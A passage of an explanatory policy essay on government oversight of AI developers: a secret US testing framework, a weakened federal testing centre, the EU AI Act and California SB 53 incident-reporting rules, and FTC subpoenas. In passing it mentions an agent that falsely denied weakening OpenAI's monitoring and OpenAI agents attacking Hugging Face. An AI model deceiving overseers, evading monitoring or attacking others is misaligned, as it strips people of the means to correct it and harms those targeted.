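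The government has kept the testing framework secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance redacted and argued that Trump was regulating AI while publicly opposing regulation. Protect Democracy's lead counsel warned that terms known only to powerful officials and companies were "fertile ground for corruption". The government later reached an agreement with the group over the documents but declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

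Some secrecy is sensible, since a developer could prepare a model for a test it had seen. But officials could publish the criteria for a good result and the consequences of a bad one without revealing any questions. Unless they do, a developer can't tell whether officials treat it the same way as its rivals, and the public can't check whether officials keep their promises or go easy on a favoured company.

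The body that does the testing is also weaker than it was. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. METR raised commitments worth about seven times CAISSI's annual budget in six months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes turmoil at the centre, which hired a director in April and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting head since. It has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

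Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. No one has produced an example of the White House changing a finding, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders would have no original to compare with an altered version.

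An informal reporting line also affects what developers expect. A company that gives test results to a technical agency might reasonably expect engineers to judge them. If the results also reach political staff who want a national success, or who are angry with the company over something else, the company has to guess how those staff will react. This could make an honest company more guarded and a company with good political connections less careful.

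### Duties backed by law

Two laws require developers to report certain incidents. One is the EU's AI Act, under which companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, a first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

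California's SB 53, signed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

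Whether a penalty deters concealment depends heavily on its size. Suppose a developer has yearly sales of $10 billion, and disclosing an incident would delay a release by a week and lose it a tenth of that week's sales, or about $19 million. A single $1 million fine under California's law would not deter it from concealing the incident, even if discovery were certain. The largest possible European fine would be $300 million, which would be enough if the chance of paying it were at least 6%. California's law would still add to the incentive to disclose if a violation also led to lawsuits or made customers lose trust in the developer.

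Both laws also leave out many incidents. SB 53 generally covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so the visa applications and the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The agent that falsely denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring might qualify. The developer makes that judgment first, and if it decides not to report the case, state officials may never learn of it and so can't disagree.

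Developers in the United States also face a more general legal threat, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. Prosecutors have used that law against the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. A company that stays silent usually commits no such offence unless it has a duty to speak. Officials could therefore gain a good deal from a voluntary process by asking every developer the same precise questions, in writing and on a fixed schedule. A company could decline to answer, but its refusal would be visible, and a knowingly false answer could lead to prosecution.

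### What anyone has enforced so far

By early December 2026, governments had opened several cases but had not finished any of the major ones. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI also faces a private class action over the attack. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, Duball writes. Neither incident-reporting law appears to have led to a fine yet.

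The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena considerably raises the chance of discovery because it can force a company to hand over internal emails it would not volunteer. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

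The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. A developer that reports an incident to the task force is therefore telling the head of an agency already investigating the two leading companies. The aviation regulator avoided this conflict by having NASA receive pilots' reports. The task force could similarly have a separate office receive reports and limit how the FTC may use those filed promptly. Otherwise, companies' lawyers may advise them to report only what they expect to become public anyway.

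The court cases so far also mainly concern harm that OpenAI's agents did, not whether the company reported it honestly. A large penalty against OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack would teach developers to control their agents better, but would not necessarily make them more willing to report the next incident. To encourage reporting, a government would have to penalise companies that hide or delay reports, and treat companies that promptly report similar incidents noticeably better.
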